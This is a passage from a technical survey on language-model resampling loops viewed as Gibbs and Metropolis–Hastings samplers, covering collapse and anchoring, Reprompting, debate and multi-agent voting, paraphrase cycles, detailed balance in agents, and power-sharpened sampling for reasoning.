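In preliminary runs, the loop sometimes collapsed, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the loop over-optimised towards a narrow set of coherent but inaccurate solutions and amplified noise from the early rounds.

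In a simplified model, solutions come in two styles, and each redraw adopts a style with probability equal to its share among the other solutions. If 100 problems start evenly split between the styles and the loop redraws one solution at a time, all the solutions end up in the same style after about 7,000 redraws on average. Either style is equally likely to be the one that remains. If one style usually leads to right answers and the other to wrong ones, accuracy will differ greatly between runs, even though every run starts the same way.

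In a separate experiment, Qiu and colleagues ran the loop for 2,048 rounds with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones. The scientific answers gradually adopted the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues describe this setup as lightly cherry-picked and report less consistent results in two others. A single shift also cannot show how much time the loop would spend in each style over a longer run, but it does show that a set of answers can become more alike without becoming more useful. They recommend stopping early when quality starts to fall, which means not running the loop to its limit.

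To anchor the loop to its starting point in the GSM8K runs, the program drew each new solution from an equal mixture of two predictions, one based on the current solutions and one based on the initial context. This reduced the collapses and made the runs more consistent.

The anchor halves every influence coefficient between answers. The prediction from the initial context doesn't depend on the current answers, so changing one of them can move the mixture only half as far as before. Without the anchor, a loop that redraws one answer at a time mixes fast if the total influence on each answer is below 1. With the anchor, it is enough for the original total to be below 2.

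In the two-style model, changing one of the other 99 solutions moves the prediction by 1/99, so the total influence is exactly 1 and the condition barely fails. Adding an anchor that picks each style half the time lowers the total to 1/2, and the loop comes within a total variation distance of 0.01 of its limit after at most about 1,850 redraws. In that limit, the share of each style stays near 50%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, instead of ending at 0% or 100% as it does without the anchor.

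However, an anchor can make compatible conditionals incompatible. Let A and B each match the other with probability 0.9, so that both odds ratios are 81, and suppose that the initial context gives A a "yes" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5. The mixtures are:

- P(A=1 | B=1) = 0.85 and P(A=1 | B=0) = 0.45, with an odds ratio of 6.93
- P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.70 and P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.30, with an odds ratio of 5.44

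No joint distribution has both conditionals. The conflict is small, since the answers agree 72% of the time just after A is redrawn and 70% just after B is redrawn. The anchor has a larger effect on agreement, which is 90% without it. Each full cycle with the anchor leaves 16% of the error present at its start, compared with 64% without the anchor.

Averaging the logarithms of the two predictions and rescaling would avoid the new conflict. The anchor would then multiply the joint distribution by a separate factor for each answer, and both odds ratios would be 9. This is easy for one-token answers, but a long solution would require rescaling over every possible text. The ordinary mixture only requires choosing one of two prompts at random.

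Anchoring also limits how far the loop can improve. If solutions drawn from the initial context are right about 25% of the time, as the first ones were, then those drawn from the current context must be right about 46% of the time for overall accuracy to reach 35.6%. That 46% is close to the accuracy Meta reports. On the same assumption, a final accuracy of 44.9% would require about two-thirds of the solutions drawn from the current context to be right, which seems too high for this model. The rerun may therefore have used a different sampling rule or measured accuracy differently.

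Kim and colleagues found that a similar device helps when a model answers one question repeatedly. They first collected answers from separate calls to the model and put them in the prompt as "seed answers". Five seed answers removed most of the early drift in the commonsense example. Missing-data imputation is anchored by observed entries, but in both of these cases the anchor is the model's own output, so it can keep the loop close to the model's initial mistakes.

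### Reprompting

Correct answers make a stronger anchor. Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic (2023), in *Reprompting*, had already used them in a loop of this kind to find good worked examples for prompts. They started with 20 training problems whose answers they knew and had a model write a solution to each. The loop then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the problems at random.
2. Pick five solutions to other problems at random and put them in the prompt as examples.
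3. Have the model write a new solution to the chosen problem.
4. If its final answer is right, replace the old solution. If it is wrong, keep the old solution 99% of the time.

The loop runs for up to 20,000 iterations and ends early if training accuracy stops rising. Xu and colleagues then use the solutions that work best as examples for new problems.

They present this as Gibbs sampling from a joint distribution over the solutions, assuming that the model's predictions hardly depend on which five examples it sees. They don't test whether the conditionals are compatible. When the examples are fixed, the rule in step 4 makes the long-run odds of a wrong solution a hundredth of the odds that the model writes one. If the model solves the problem half the time, about 1% of the stored solutions will be wrong, but if it solves it 5% of the time, about 16% will be.

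On 20 reasoning tasks, the loop's prompts scored an average of 9.4 percentage points higher than prompts written by people. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the loop's prompt scored 79.5% on GSM8K, compared with 75.6% for the human-written prompt and 45.6% with no examples. On prealgebra problems, however, the loop's prompt scored 43.8%, lower than the human-written prompt's 54.0%.

Much of the improvement came from checking solutions against known answers. The full method, which rejects 99% of wrong solutions, averaged 85.6% across three tasks. Accepting every new solution, right or wrong, reduced the average to 61.0%, while rejecting every wrong solution reduced it to 77.8%. Preventing the model from combining several earlier solutions reduced it to 80.2%. Xu and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer may contain a useful strategy that later solutions can build on.

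There is good evidence that some of these loops did not reach a limit that was independent of where they started. Xu and colleagues ran the loop with an older model, InstructGPT, and changed only which model wrote the initial solutions. On a task about sequences of events, accuracy was 28.4% when InstructGPT wrote them and 99.2% when ChatGPT did. On a counting task, the accuracies were 42.8% and 99.6%, respectively. A loop that had converged to a single limit would have given similar results from both starts.

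The sampling settings may partly explain the gap. The program sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up half the probability, so the conditionals gave all other tokens zero probability and the loop was not guaranteed to have a single limit. Slow mixing could also explain the gap, since InstructGPT rarely wrote varied solutions without examples and may have needed far more iterations to find the strategies that ChatGPT supplied at the start.

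## Debate and repeated revision of free text

In a debate between two copies of a language model, one argues that a claim is true and the other that it is false, and each revises its argument after reading the other's. If each debater sees only the other's current argument, the debate is a two-variable resampling loop like the one over the Polaris and North Star answers, except that each variable is free text. Qiu and colleagues therefore describe debate as an exact instance of their method. They state in Proposition 4.4 that the pair of arguments converges to the softmax over coherence, the distribution that favours answers with a high joint probability.

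### The order of turns

Whether the proposition is right depends on which argument each debater answers. In an ordinary debate, the opponent answers the proponent's latest argument and the proponent then answers that reply, which makes the debate a fixed cycle through two variables. This cycle has the intended limit if the conditionals are positive and obey the chain rule.

The pseudocode in Qiu and colleagues' appendix uses a different order. In round t + 1, the opponent answers the proponent's argument from round t, and the proponent answers the opponent's argument from round t. Neither sees the other's new argument, so this is a parallel update, and in the limit the two arguments are independent. The pseudocode also never sets the opponent's first argument, which the first round needs. Qiu and colleagues say their convergence proof is "agnostic" to the change in timing, but they check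 detailed balance only for steps that change one argument, and a parallel step can change both.

When two yes-or-no answers match 90% of the time, updating them in parallel reduces their agreement to 50%. Parallel updates would likewise remove the connection between the arguments of two debaters who usually pick each other's topic, however much the program sharpens the probabilities.

A simple fix is to report the proponent's argument from round t with the opponent's reply from round t + 1, instead of two arguments from the same round. When the conditionals are compatible, this pair has the intended joint distribution in the long run.

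### Debaters with opposed instructions

A debate may also give each side its own instructions, for example telling one to defend a position and the other to attack it. The two conditionals then come from different prompts, and nothing ensures that they are compatible.

Suppose the opponent has a 0.9 probability of attacking the topic the proponent has just raised, while the proponent has a 0.7 probability of changing the subject. These conditionals are incompatible, like those of the agreeable participant and the contrarian. The arguments share a topic 90% of the time just after the opponent speaks and 30% of the time just after the proponent speaks. However many rounds the debate runs, a judge who reads only the final pair will usually see a direct exchange if the opponent speaks last and an evasion if the proponent does.

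The conflict arises because the debaters respond to each other in different ways. Opposition alone does not cause it. If both debaters change the subject with probability 0.9, both odds ratios are 1/81, so a joint distribution exists.

### Loops that keep their history

In many debates, each side sees the whole transcript. The state then grows with every turn and can never return to an earlier value, so the loop has no stationary distribution over transcripts. The answers may still converge, but different runs can converge to different answers.

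The standard example is the Pólya urn. Start with one "yes" ball and one "no" ball, draw a ball at random, and put it back with a copy of itself. If Y of the T balls are "yes", the expected share of "yes" after the next draw is

(Y + Y/T) / (T + 1) = Y/T.

The average share over many runs therefore stays at 50%. Each run also settles, because a quantity that stays between 0 and 1 and has an expected change of zero at every step converges with probability one.

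A particular sequence of n draws with k "yes" results has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the results. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of k "yes" results in total is 1/(n + 1). Every count is therefore equally likely. The final proportion is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so half of all runs end up below 25% or above 75%. The early draws matter most. If eight of the first ten are "yes", the final share has a mean of about 75% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

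The urn's conditionals are compatible. Suppose a program keeps exactly ten answers and redraws one at a time, applying the urn's rule to the other nine answers and the two original balls. This is a true Gibbs sampler. Every run visits all the counts from 0 to 10 and spends an eleventh of its time on each. The urn's results depend on early draws only because it adds answers instead of replacing them.

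A model that adds its own answers to its prompt behaves like a Pólya urn to the extent that its next answer follows the proportions of the answers already there. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence that all runs share a limit. The predictions that Kim and colleagues saw level off after about five answers could level off somewhere else in another run. If the program drops the oldest answers when the prompt is full, the number of possible states is finite again and positivity guarantees a single limit, though reaching it may take a very long time.

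Qiu and colleagues analyse a shorter version of this loop, the "simple bootstrap", which answers each question once, in random order, with all the earlier answers in the prompt. At β = 1, the chain rule makes the result an exact draw from the softmax over coherence. For β near 1, the total variation distance between the bootstrap's output distribution and that softmax is at most a constant times |β − 1| (their Proposition 4.5).

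The proof also requires that, for each question, the model's prediction approach a fixed distribution as earlier answers accumulate. After n answers, the average distance from that distribution must be at most C/n^α for some α above 1, whatever those answers were. The urn violates this condition because it predicts "yes" with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n "yes" answers and 1/(n + 2) after n "no" answers. A model that keeps learning from its own answers also violates it, and answers are usually accumulated so that the model can learn from them.

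The urn also shows how far apart the two distributions can be when β is not close to 1. With ten questions at β = 1, all the answers are the same 18% of the time under both distributions. At β = 2, this rises to 88% under the softmax over coherence but only 60% under the bootstrap, because the bootstrap sharpens each answer without accounting for the later ones.

### Debate among several agents

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use an urn to model debates in which several copies of a model answer the same question. In each round, every agent reads the previous round's answers and then answers again, and a majority vote decides the final answer. In their model, an agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of a running count, and the agent adds the answers it reads to the count. Suppose an agent has a total count of T, a belief p in the right answer, and reads N answers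 from agents whose average belief is also p. Its expected new belief is

(T·p + N·p) / (T + N) = p.

Debate therefore leaves the expected belief unchanged. Choi and colleagues checked this by measuring the average accuracy of five agents after each round and report that it stayed essentially flat.

Unlike in the model, the prompts in the real loop contain only the latest round of answers, so there is no running count and the state has a fixed size. If every answer always had some chance of appearing, average accuracy after many rounds would be the same for any set of first answers, so it could not stay at its starting value for every set. Flat average accuracy over a few rounds is not enough to distinguish this loop from an urn.

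It also fits a third possibility, copying, as in the two-style model of a batch of solutions. If every agent copies a randomly chosen answer from the previous round, the agents eventually all agree, and the chance that they agree on the right answer equals the share of agents who started with it. If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently, a majority vote before the debate is right 68% of the time, but the final consensus is right only 60% of the time. Debate can therefore make the vote worse without changing the average belief.

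The voting results have this pattern. The table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks when all five agents read one another's answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Average belief probably did fall on one task, arithmetic. The vote among five Qwen agents was right on 99% of questions without debate and 67% after three rounds. When the vote was wrong, at most two of the five can have been right, so the agents' average accuracy over all questions after debate was at most 80%. If they mostly agreed by then, their average was close to 67%, well below the 81% a single agent scored.

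Choi and colleagues also tried pulling the agents towards the majority. Letting an agent keep any answer that matched the previous majority raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 75.2%, still below the score from a vote without debate. When the program had the right answers and froze each one as soon as an agent gave it, the average rose to 82.9%. Freezing changes the loop's limit because an agent that reaches the right answer can no longer leave it.

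### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens can also create states that a loop cannot leave. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Choi and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, so once all five agents agreed, this setting may have cut off all other answers.

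The resulting zeros don't always divide the states into separate regions. In the Polaris example, where A is the answer about Polaris and B the answer about the North Star, the result depends on the threshold:

| p | Effect on the conditionals | Where the loop ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | None | One limit, with A "yes" 38% of the time |
| 0.85 | A always copies B | One limit, with each answer "yes" a third of the time |
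| 0.75 | Also, B is always "no" when A is "no" | Two "no" answers, from any start |
| 0.55 | Each answer always copies the other | Two "yes" or two "no" answers, depending on the start |

At 0.55 the loop is the same as under greedy choice.

A loop may also be unable to reach the best answers. In the sauce example, the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both foods. Pairs with mayonnaise on only one food have zero probability, so the loop can never leave the most coherent pair. It also can't reach that pair from mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries, which is where Qiu and colleagues start their worked run.

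### Paraphrases that alternate

Repeated paraphrasing has a simpler state, a single text that the program replaces with the model's rewrite at each step. The loop keeps no part of the text fixed, so it does not draw from full conditionals. It is more like a debate in which both sides have the same instructions and each rewrites the other's last text.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The texts soon began to alternate between two groups of similar wordings. They measured this as one minus the average edit distance between each text and the text two rounds earlier, so a score of 1 means that the texts are identical. The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

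In each round, the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which is close to greedy choice. A fully deterministic loop over a finite set of texts must eventually repeat a text and then cycle, so a cycle is not surprising in itself. Its length and early onset are more informative, because they suggest that a model asked to reword its own paraphrase tends to return to the wording it had paraphrased.

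The alternation continued through most attempts to break it, including when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on longer passages from 0.80 to 0.67. Texts two rounds apart then had an average distance of 0.33, still only about half the distance of 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Higher temperatures made the texts more varied, but the alternation continued until the output became nonsense. Picking one of the candidate paraphrases at random weakened the alternation with little loss of meaning.

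A text that stopped changing altogether would also get a perfect score, which matters for interpreting the other tasks' scores. Repeated polishing scored 0.86, and translation back and forth between two languages scored 0.87. In the translation loop, texts two rounds apart are in the same language, so the high score means the version in each language had nearly stopped changing.

A loop that strictly alternates between two texts has a stationary distribution, with probability 1/2 on each. It also satisfies detailed balance, since it moves from the first text to the second as often as it moves back. But the distribution after n rounds never converges, because the starting text determines which text appears in even rounds. In a loop with some randomness, the starting text's influence fades. If the loop randomly fails to switch in 1% of rounds, 74% of that influence remains after 15 rounds,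 so an experiment of that length is too short to distinguish a permanent cycle from slow convergence.

A paraphrasing loop that converged to the same limit from every starting sentence would be a failure, because the limit would not preserve the original sentence's meaning. The loop is useful only while its outputs mean the same as the original.

Wang and colleagues also added the previous paraphrase to the prompt and required the new text to differ from the two before it. The models then cycled through three wordings in a fixed order. Such a loop does not have detailed balance, because it circulates in one direction.

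### Detailed balance in agents' moves

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for this kind of circulation directly. In their main task, a model sees a word whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1 through Z = 26) and has to produce another such word. Three models each did this 20,000 times. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five.

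If detailed balance holds, each word f has a number V(f), called its potential, such that

log [P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = V(f) − V(g)

for every pair of words with moves in both directions. Song and colleagues estimated the potentials from the observed moves and measured the correlation between the two sides. For comparison, they repeated the analysis on data with randomly reassigned destinations, and on simulated data in which detailed balance held exactly. Another task had several models propose formulas to fit a dataset. As a control, GPT-5 Nano continued strings of random integers, and each predicted integer became the seed for the next string.

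| Task | Pairs | Correlation | Random destinations | Exact detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Five-letter words, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random integers, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

The word and formula tasks are closer to detailed balance than the control, but none of them reaches it, so Song and colleagues describe a tendency towards detailed balance. They also multiplied the probabilities in each direction around 140 triangles of words, much like the circuit test for two yes-or-no answers, and found that the two products roughly agreed.

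Both tests leave out most of the data. For GPT-5 Nano, about 93% of the distinct moves between words never occurred in reverse, so the main comparison excludes them. Strongly one-way moves, which would be the clearest violations, are the most likely to be excluded. But most of the excluded moves occurred only once, so the lack of a return is weak evidence of a violation. In a separate check, the excluded moves were broadly consistent with the fitted potentials, but the check could only set limits on each ratio.

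The Claude results cannot test detailed balance. Once the loop had left its starting words, every valid move was between "ATTITUDE" and one of three other words. These moves form a star, which has no cycles, so detailed balance holds whatever the probabilities are.

Detailed balance also doesn't guarantee a single limit, because two separate regions could each satisfy it. Song and colleagues therefore checked which words GPT-5 Nano could reach from which others. Of the 645 words, 630 formed one connected group. They describe the other 15 as states that the loop passes through and leaves, but the model never received any of those words as a prompt, so where the loop would go from them is unknown.

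The most direct evidence about starting points comes from 100 runs of ten steps each, some of which began with nonsense such as "TTTTT". Gemini reached "ATTITUDE" in 99 of them, after one step on average, and Claude reached it in 89. Reaching the same word from such different starts is better evidence for a common limit than repeating a word within a single run, although ten steps could be too few to find a region that is hard to reach.

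That limit has little variety. In these runs, Gemini went back and forth between two words, much as the paraphrasing loops did, with "ATTITUDE" making up 54% of its valid answers and "DISCIPLINE" the other 46%. In the formula task, the models tended to move towards formulas with a low potential, but Song and colleagues note that these did not necessarily fit the data better.

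## Loops that accept or reject each change by a score

Song and colleagues had to test their agents' moves for detailed balance because nothing in the loop guaranteed it. A program can guarantee it by treating each redraw as a proposal that it may reject. To do this, it needs a score that assigns a positive weight w(x) to every complete state x. The target distribution gives each state a probability proportional to its weight.

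If the loop is at x and the model proposes x′, the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, [w(x′) · q(x | x′)] / [w(x) · q(x′ | x)]),

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. After a rejection the loop stays at x for another step.

Suppose the state is a single answer, with a weight of 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", so the target is "yes" 75% of the time. The model proposes "yes" with probability 0.9, whatever the current answer is, so a loop that accepted every proposal would be at "yes" 90% of the time. For a move from "yes" to "no", the ratio in the rule is (1 × 0.9)/(3 × 0.1) = 3, so the program always accepts it. For a move from "no" to "yes", the ratio is 1/3, so the program accepts one proposal in three. At the target, the loop moves from "yes" to "no" on 7.5% of steps (0.75 × 0.1) and from "no" to "yes" on the same share (0.25 × 0.9 × 1/3).

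The two rates match for any weights and any proposals. When the loop is at its target, the frequency of moves from x to x′ is proportional to w(x) · q(x′ | x) times the acceptance probability, which equals

min(w(x) · q(x′ | x), w(x′) · q(x | x′)).

This expression stays the same when x and x′ are swapped, so each accept-or-reject step keeps the target stationary, even if the proposals don't come from a joint distribution. The scan order therefore no longer affects the limit, provided the loop can get from any state to any other. The normalising constant Z cancels in the ratio, so the program doesn't have to compute it. If the proposals are the target's own full conditionals, the ratio is always 1 and the loop is an ordinary Gibbs sampler.

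The rule guarantees nothing about speed. A loop that rejects most proposals can take extremely long to reach its target.

### BERT with an explicit score

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) applied this rule to BERT-style models in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*. Their program masks a token, draws a replacement from the model's prediction, and accepts or rejects the new text. They tried two scores. The "raw" score adds up the model's unnormalised score for each token when that token is masked, as in Wang and Cho's Markov random field. The "normalised" score adds up the tokens' log probabilities instead, so the weight of a text is its pseudo-likelihood.

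With pseudo-likelihood weights, the Polaris and North Star answers agree 95% of the time in the limit, under any scan order. Without the acceptance rule, they agree 72% to 90% of the time, depending on where the loop stops. Agreement is higher with the rule because the program rejects most changes that would break it. When both answers are "yes", the model proposes changing the North Star answer to "no" with probability 0.4, and the program accepts only one in nine of these proposals.

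Goyal and colleagues compared loops with and without the accept-or-reject rule on German-to-English translation, using a masked model trained for that task. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The program drew its proposals with top-p sampling, and the rows below are for runs that used the normalised score.

| p | BLEU, every redraw accepted | Steps that change the text | BLEU, with the rule | Steps that change the text |
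|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.03 | 36% | 24.74 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 18.04 | 22% | 26.15 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 23.25 | 10% | 27.35 | 7% |
| 0.80 | 23.55 | 6% | 27.23 | 5% |

Both loops started from the same text, but the plain loop's translations kept getting worse as it ran, so any limit it was approaching was worse than its starting point. The accept/reject rule prevented this, but cutting off unlikely tokens also prevented most of it, reducing the gap between the loops from nearly 16 points to less than 4. At p = 0.80 both loops rarely change anything, so they may score well only because they stay near a reasonable first draft. The cut-off also weakens the theorem. If the current token is outside the permitted set, the model could never propose the reverse move, so q(x | x′) is zero and the program has to keep that token until its neighbours change.

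In open-ended generation, three people rated the fluency of text from the larger version of BERT on a four-point scale. The average was 1.15 without the rule and 2.25 with the rule and the raw score. However, the plain loop in this test drew from BERT's full distribution. When Wang and Cho limited the same kind of loop to the 100 most probable tokens, their raters gave the larger BERT 2.37. The raters were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a simple cut-off can improve fluency about as much as the rule does.

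The rule also takes a lot of computation, because scoring a text requires masking each of its tokens in turn. A step on a 40-token text therefore takes about 40 times as many predictions as a plain redraw. In open-ended generation, only about one in ten of these steps changed the text, which Goyal and colleagues recognise as a sign of slow mixing.

### Four joint distributions for a pair of tokens

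The rule makes the loop converge to the chosen distribution, but it doesn't determine which distribution to choose. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) compares four ways of building a joint distribution from BERT's predictions. It keeps all but two tokens in a sentence fixed so that each joint distribution can be calculated exactly. Here, q(a | b) is BERT's prediction of the first token given the second, and q(b | a) is the reverse.

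- **Independent product.** Mask both tokens and multiply the two separate predictions. This ignores any dependence between the tokens.
- **Random field.** Give each pair the weight q(a | b) · q(b | a), which is its pseudo-likelihood.
- **Hammersley–Clifford–Besag.** Choose a reference pair (a′, b′) and give each pair the weight [q(a | b)/q(a′ | b)] · [q(b | a′)/q(b′ | a′)]. This multiplies ratios along a path from the reference pair, as in the compatibility test for two answers. With compatible conditionals, the result is the true joint distribution for any reference pair.
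- **Arnold–Gokhale.** Find the joint distribution whose own conditionals are closest to BERT's, as measured by the total KL divergence over every possible neighbouring token.

They scored each joint distribution by its perplexity on the real pairs of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. These are the results for the smaller version of BERT on sentences from SNLI, a collection of short English sentences:

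| Joint distribution | Adjacent tokens | Random pairs of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent product | 74.68 | 19.01 |
| Random field | 126.05 | 21.65 |
| Hammersley–Clifford–Besag | 589.02 | 22.62 |
| Arnold–Gokhale | 21.59 | 12.68 |

Perplexity is an average per token, so the Arnold–Gokhale distribution's 21.59, compared with the independent product's 74.68, means that it typically gives a real adjacent pair about 12 times the probability. The random field did worse than the independent product, even though the random field allows the two tokens to depend on each other.

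One of their examples shows how this can happen. They masked "man is" in "The man is at the casino". BERT gives "is" a probability of about 0.02 after "man", but it gives "man" only about 0.00002 before "is". For "man was", the two probabilities are 0.33 and 0.03. The field multiplies the two probabilities, so a single very low one is enough to give a pair a very low weight. Here, "man was" gets about 25,000 times the weight of "man is".

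The Hammersley–Clifford–Besag method can go wrong when conditionals are incompatible, because its result then depends on the reference pair. In the Polaris example, the chance of a "yes" about Polaris is 65% if the reference is two "no" answers and 21% if it is two "yes" answers. Torroba Hennigen and Kim used the most likely pair under the independent product, and found in early tests that the choice of pair made little difference for BERT.

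The Arnold–Gokhale method needs no reference pair. It starts with a uniform table of probabilities p and repeatedly replaces each entry with a value proportional to

[q(a | b) + q(b | a)] / [1/p(a) + 1/p(b)],

where p(a) and p(b) are the current marginals. For the Polaris example this settles on a distribution in which the answers agree 81.0% of the time and the Polaris answer is "yes" 40.3% of the time. The equal random scan, which has no score at all, gives 81.2% and 38.2%. The two can differ more in other cases, but here the plain loop comes much closer to the best of the four constructions than a loop with pseudo-likelihood weights would.

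The method is infeasible for whole texts because it has to sum the whole table in every round to get the marginals. BERT's vocabulary has about 28,000 tokens, so the table for two positions has about 800 million entries, and the table for a 20-token text would have about 10⁸⁹. Computing the weight of one text in the random field takes only one prediction per token. A Metropolis–Hastings loop can therefore use the random field but not the distribution that fits real text better.

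These results seem to conflict with those of Goyal and colleagues, who got better text by sampling from a random field. The conflict is sharpest for the raw score, which produced their most fluent open-ended text but had a perplexity of 13,568 on adjacent tokens when Torroba Hennigen and Kim measured it. However, the two tests measure different things. Perplexity heavily penalises a distribution that gives some real pairs almost no probability, whereas raters see only the texts the loop produces. A field exaggerates the dependence between tokens, much as a low temperature exaggerates preferences. In the Polaris example, it raises agreement to 95%. This exaggeration can make samples more fluent while excluding a lot of ordinary language.

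### Sharpening a model's own joint distribution

Multiplying a left-to-right model's next-token probabilities gives the probability p(x) of any text, so there is no need to construct a joint distribution. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used p(x) as a score to test whether sampling likelier solutions would improve a model's reasoning as much as reinforcement learning does. Their target distribution gives each text a probability proportional to p(x)^α, with α = 4.

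Lowering the temperature is different because it sharpens each next-token choice without considering what can follow it. In the sauce example, sharpening whole pairs with α = 4 raises the probability of mayonnaise on both foods from 30% to 68%. Sharpening one answer at a time instead lowers it to 21%, because each of the other two burger sauces is more likely than mayonnaise when the fries are not yet considered.

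The algorithm builds a solution in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Extend the text by one block, sampling at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and redraw everything from there to the end, again at temperature 1/α.
3. Accept or reject the new ending by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with w(x) = p(x)^α.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

At each position, a proposal at temperature 1/α draws a token with probability p(token)^α / S, where S is the sum of p(v)^α over all tokens v. The powers of p cancel between the weights and the proposal probabilities, so the acceptance ratio is the product of the S values along the new ending divided by the product along the old one. S is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and smaller when it spreads probability over several. The rule therefore favors endings in which the model's probability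 is concentrated at each step. For example, the program accepts a switch from mayonnaise on both foods to another pair only one time in eight, because the model splits its probability evenly between two options for the second sauce in the other pair.

Karan and Du compared their method with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, for which they used mathematics problems as training data. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval).

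| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened target | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Most of the gain over ordinary sampling comes from the low temperature alone. The accept-or-reject loop adds another 3 to 15 percentage points but generates about nine times as many tokens. The largest lead over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is due in large part to GRPO making that model worse than it was before training.

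Accuracy stopped rising after about ten proposals per block, but this doesn't show that the loop had reached its target. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that a solution usually contains a few important choices, such as the method of proof, followed by many tokens that work out the consequences. To change the method, the program has to cut the text at or before the choice. If the choice comes at token 20 of a 679-token solution, the average length on MATH500, a random cut falls early enough 3% of the time. The program then has only about a 26% chance of trying another method in the last ten proposals.

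Zhou and colleagues' version cuts more often where the model's uncertainty has just increased, and adjusts the acceptance rule to keep the same target. They prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning as a branching tree, the mixing time grows with the number of choices instead of the number of tokens. Accuracy also rose in their experiments. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also move the redraws to uncertain positions and skip blocks where the model is nearly certain, which makes their sampler approximate.

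When a target has a computable score, other methods can sample it without a resampling loop. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial solutions in parallel and reweights them so that together they approximate the loop's target. It was 7 to 40 times faster than the loop and did at least as well in 13 of 16 tests. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) writes one token at a time, sampling continuations of each candidate token to estimate the token's probability under the target.

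The benefits were less clear on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On 30 problems from 2025, the loop scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most probable token. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the loop and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%, and always taking the most probable token scored 11.1%. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. This target naturally favors repetition, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. But the program made only ten proposals per block on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so slow mixing could also have contributed.

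The target itself can be a problem. Sampling several solutions and taking a majority vote on the answer is a common way to improve accuracy. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) find that replacing ordinary samples with sharpened ones made the majority-vote answer less accurate in seven of nine tests, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose three solutions lead to the right answer, each with probability 0.1. Another solution, with probability 0.2, leads to a wrong answer, and 50 more, with probability 0.01 each, lead to 50 other wrong answers. In a vote over many samples, the right answer wins by 30% to 20%. With α = 2, its share rises to 40%, so a single sample is right more often, but the leading wrong answer rises to 53% and wins the vote. With α = 4, the right answer's share falls to 16%. This happens because sharpening shifts probability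 toward the single most likely solution, while a vote depends on the total probability of all the solutions that lead to each answer.

Yang and colleagues add that the same α can barely affect one problem and leave almost no variety in the solutions to another. For α near 1, the KL divergence between the sharpened and original distributions is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of log p(x), and this variance differs greatly between problems. They suggest weighting solutions by their rank within each problem, with little extra weight for the very highest-ranked ones.

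### Labels that predict one another

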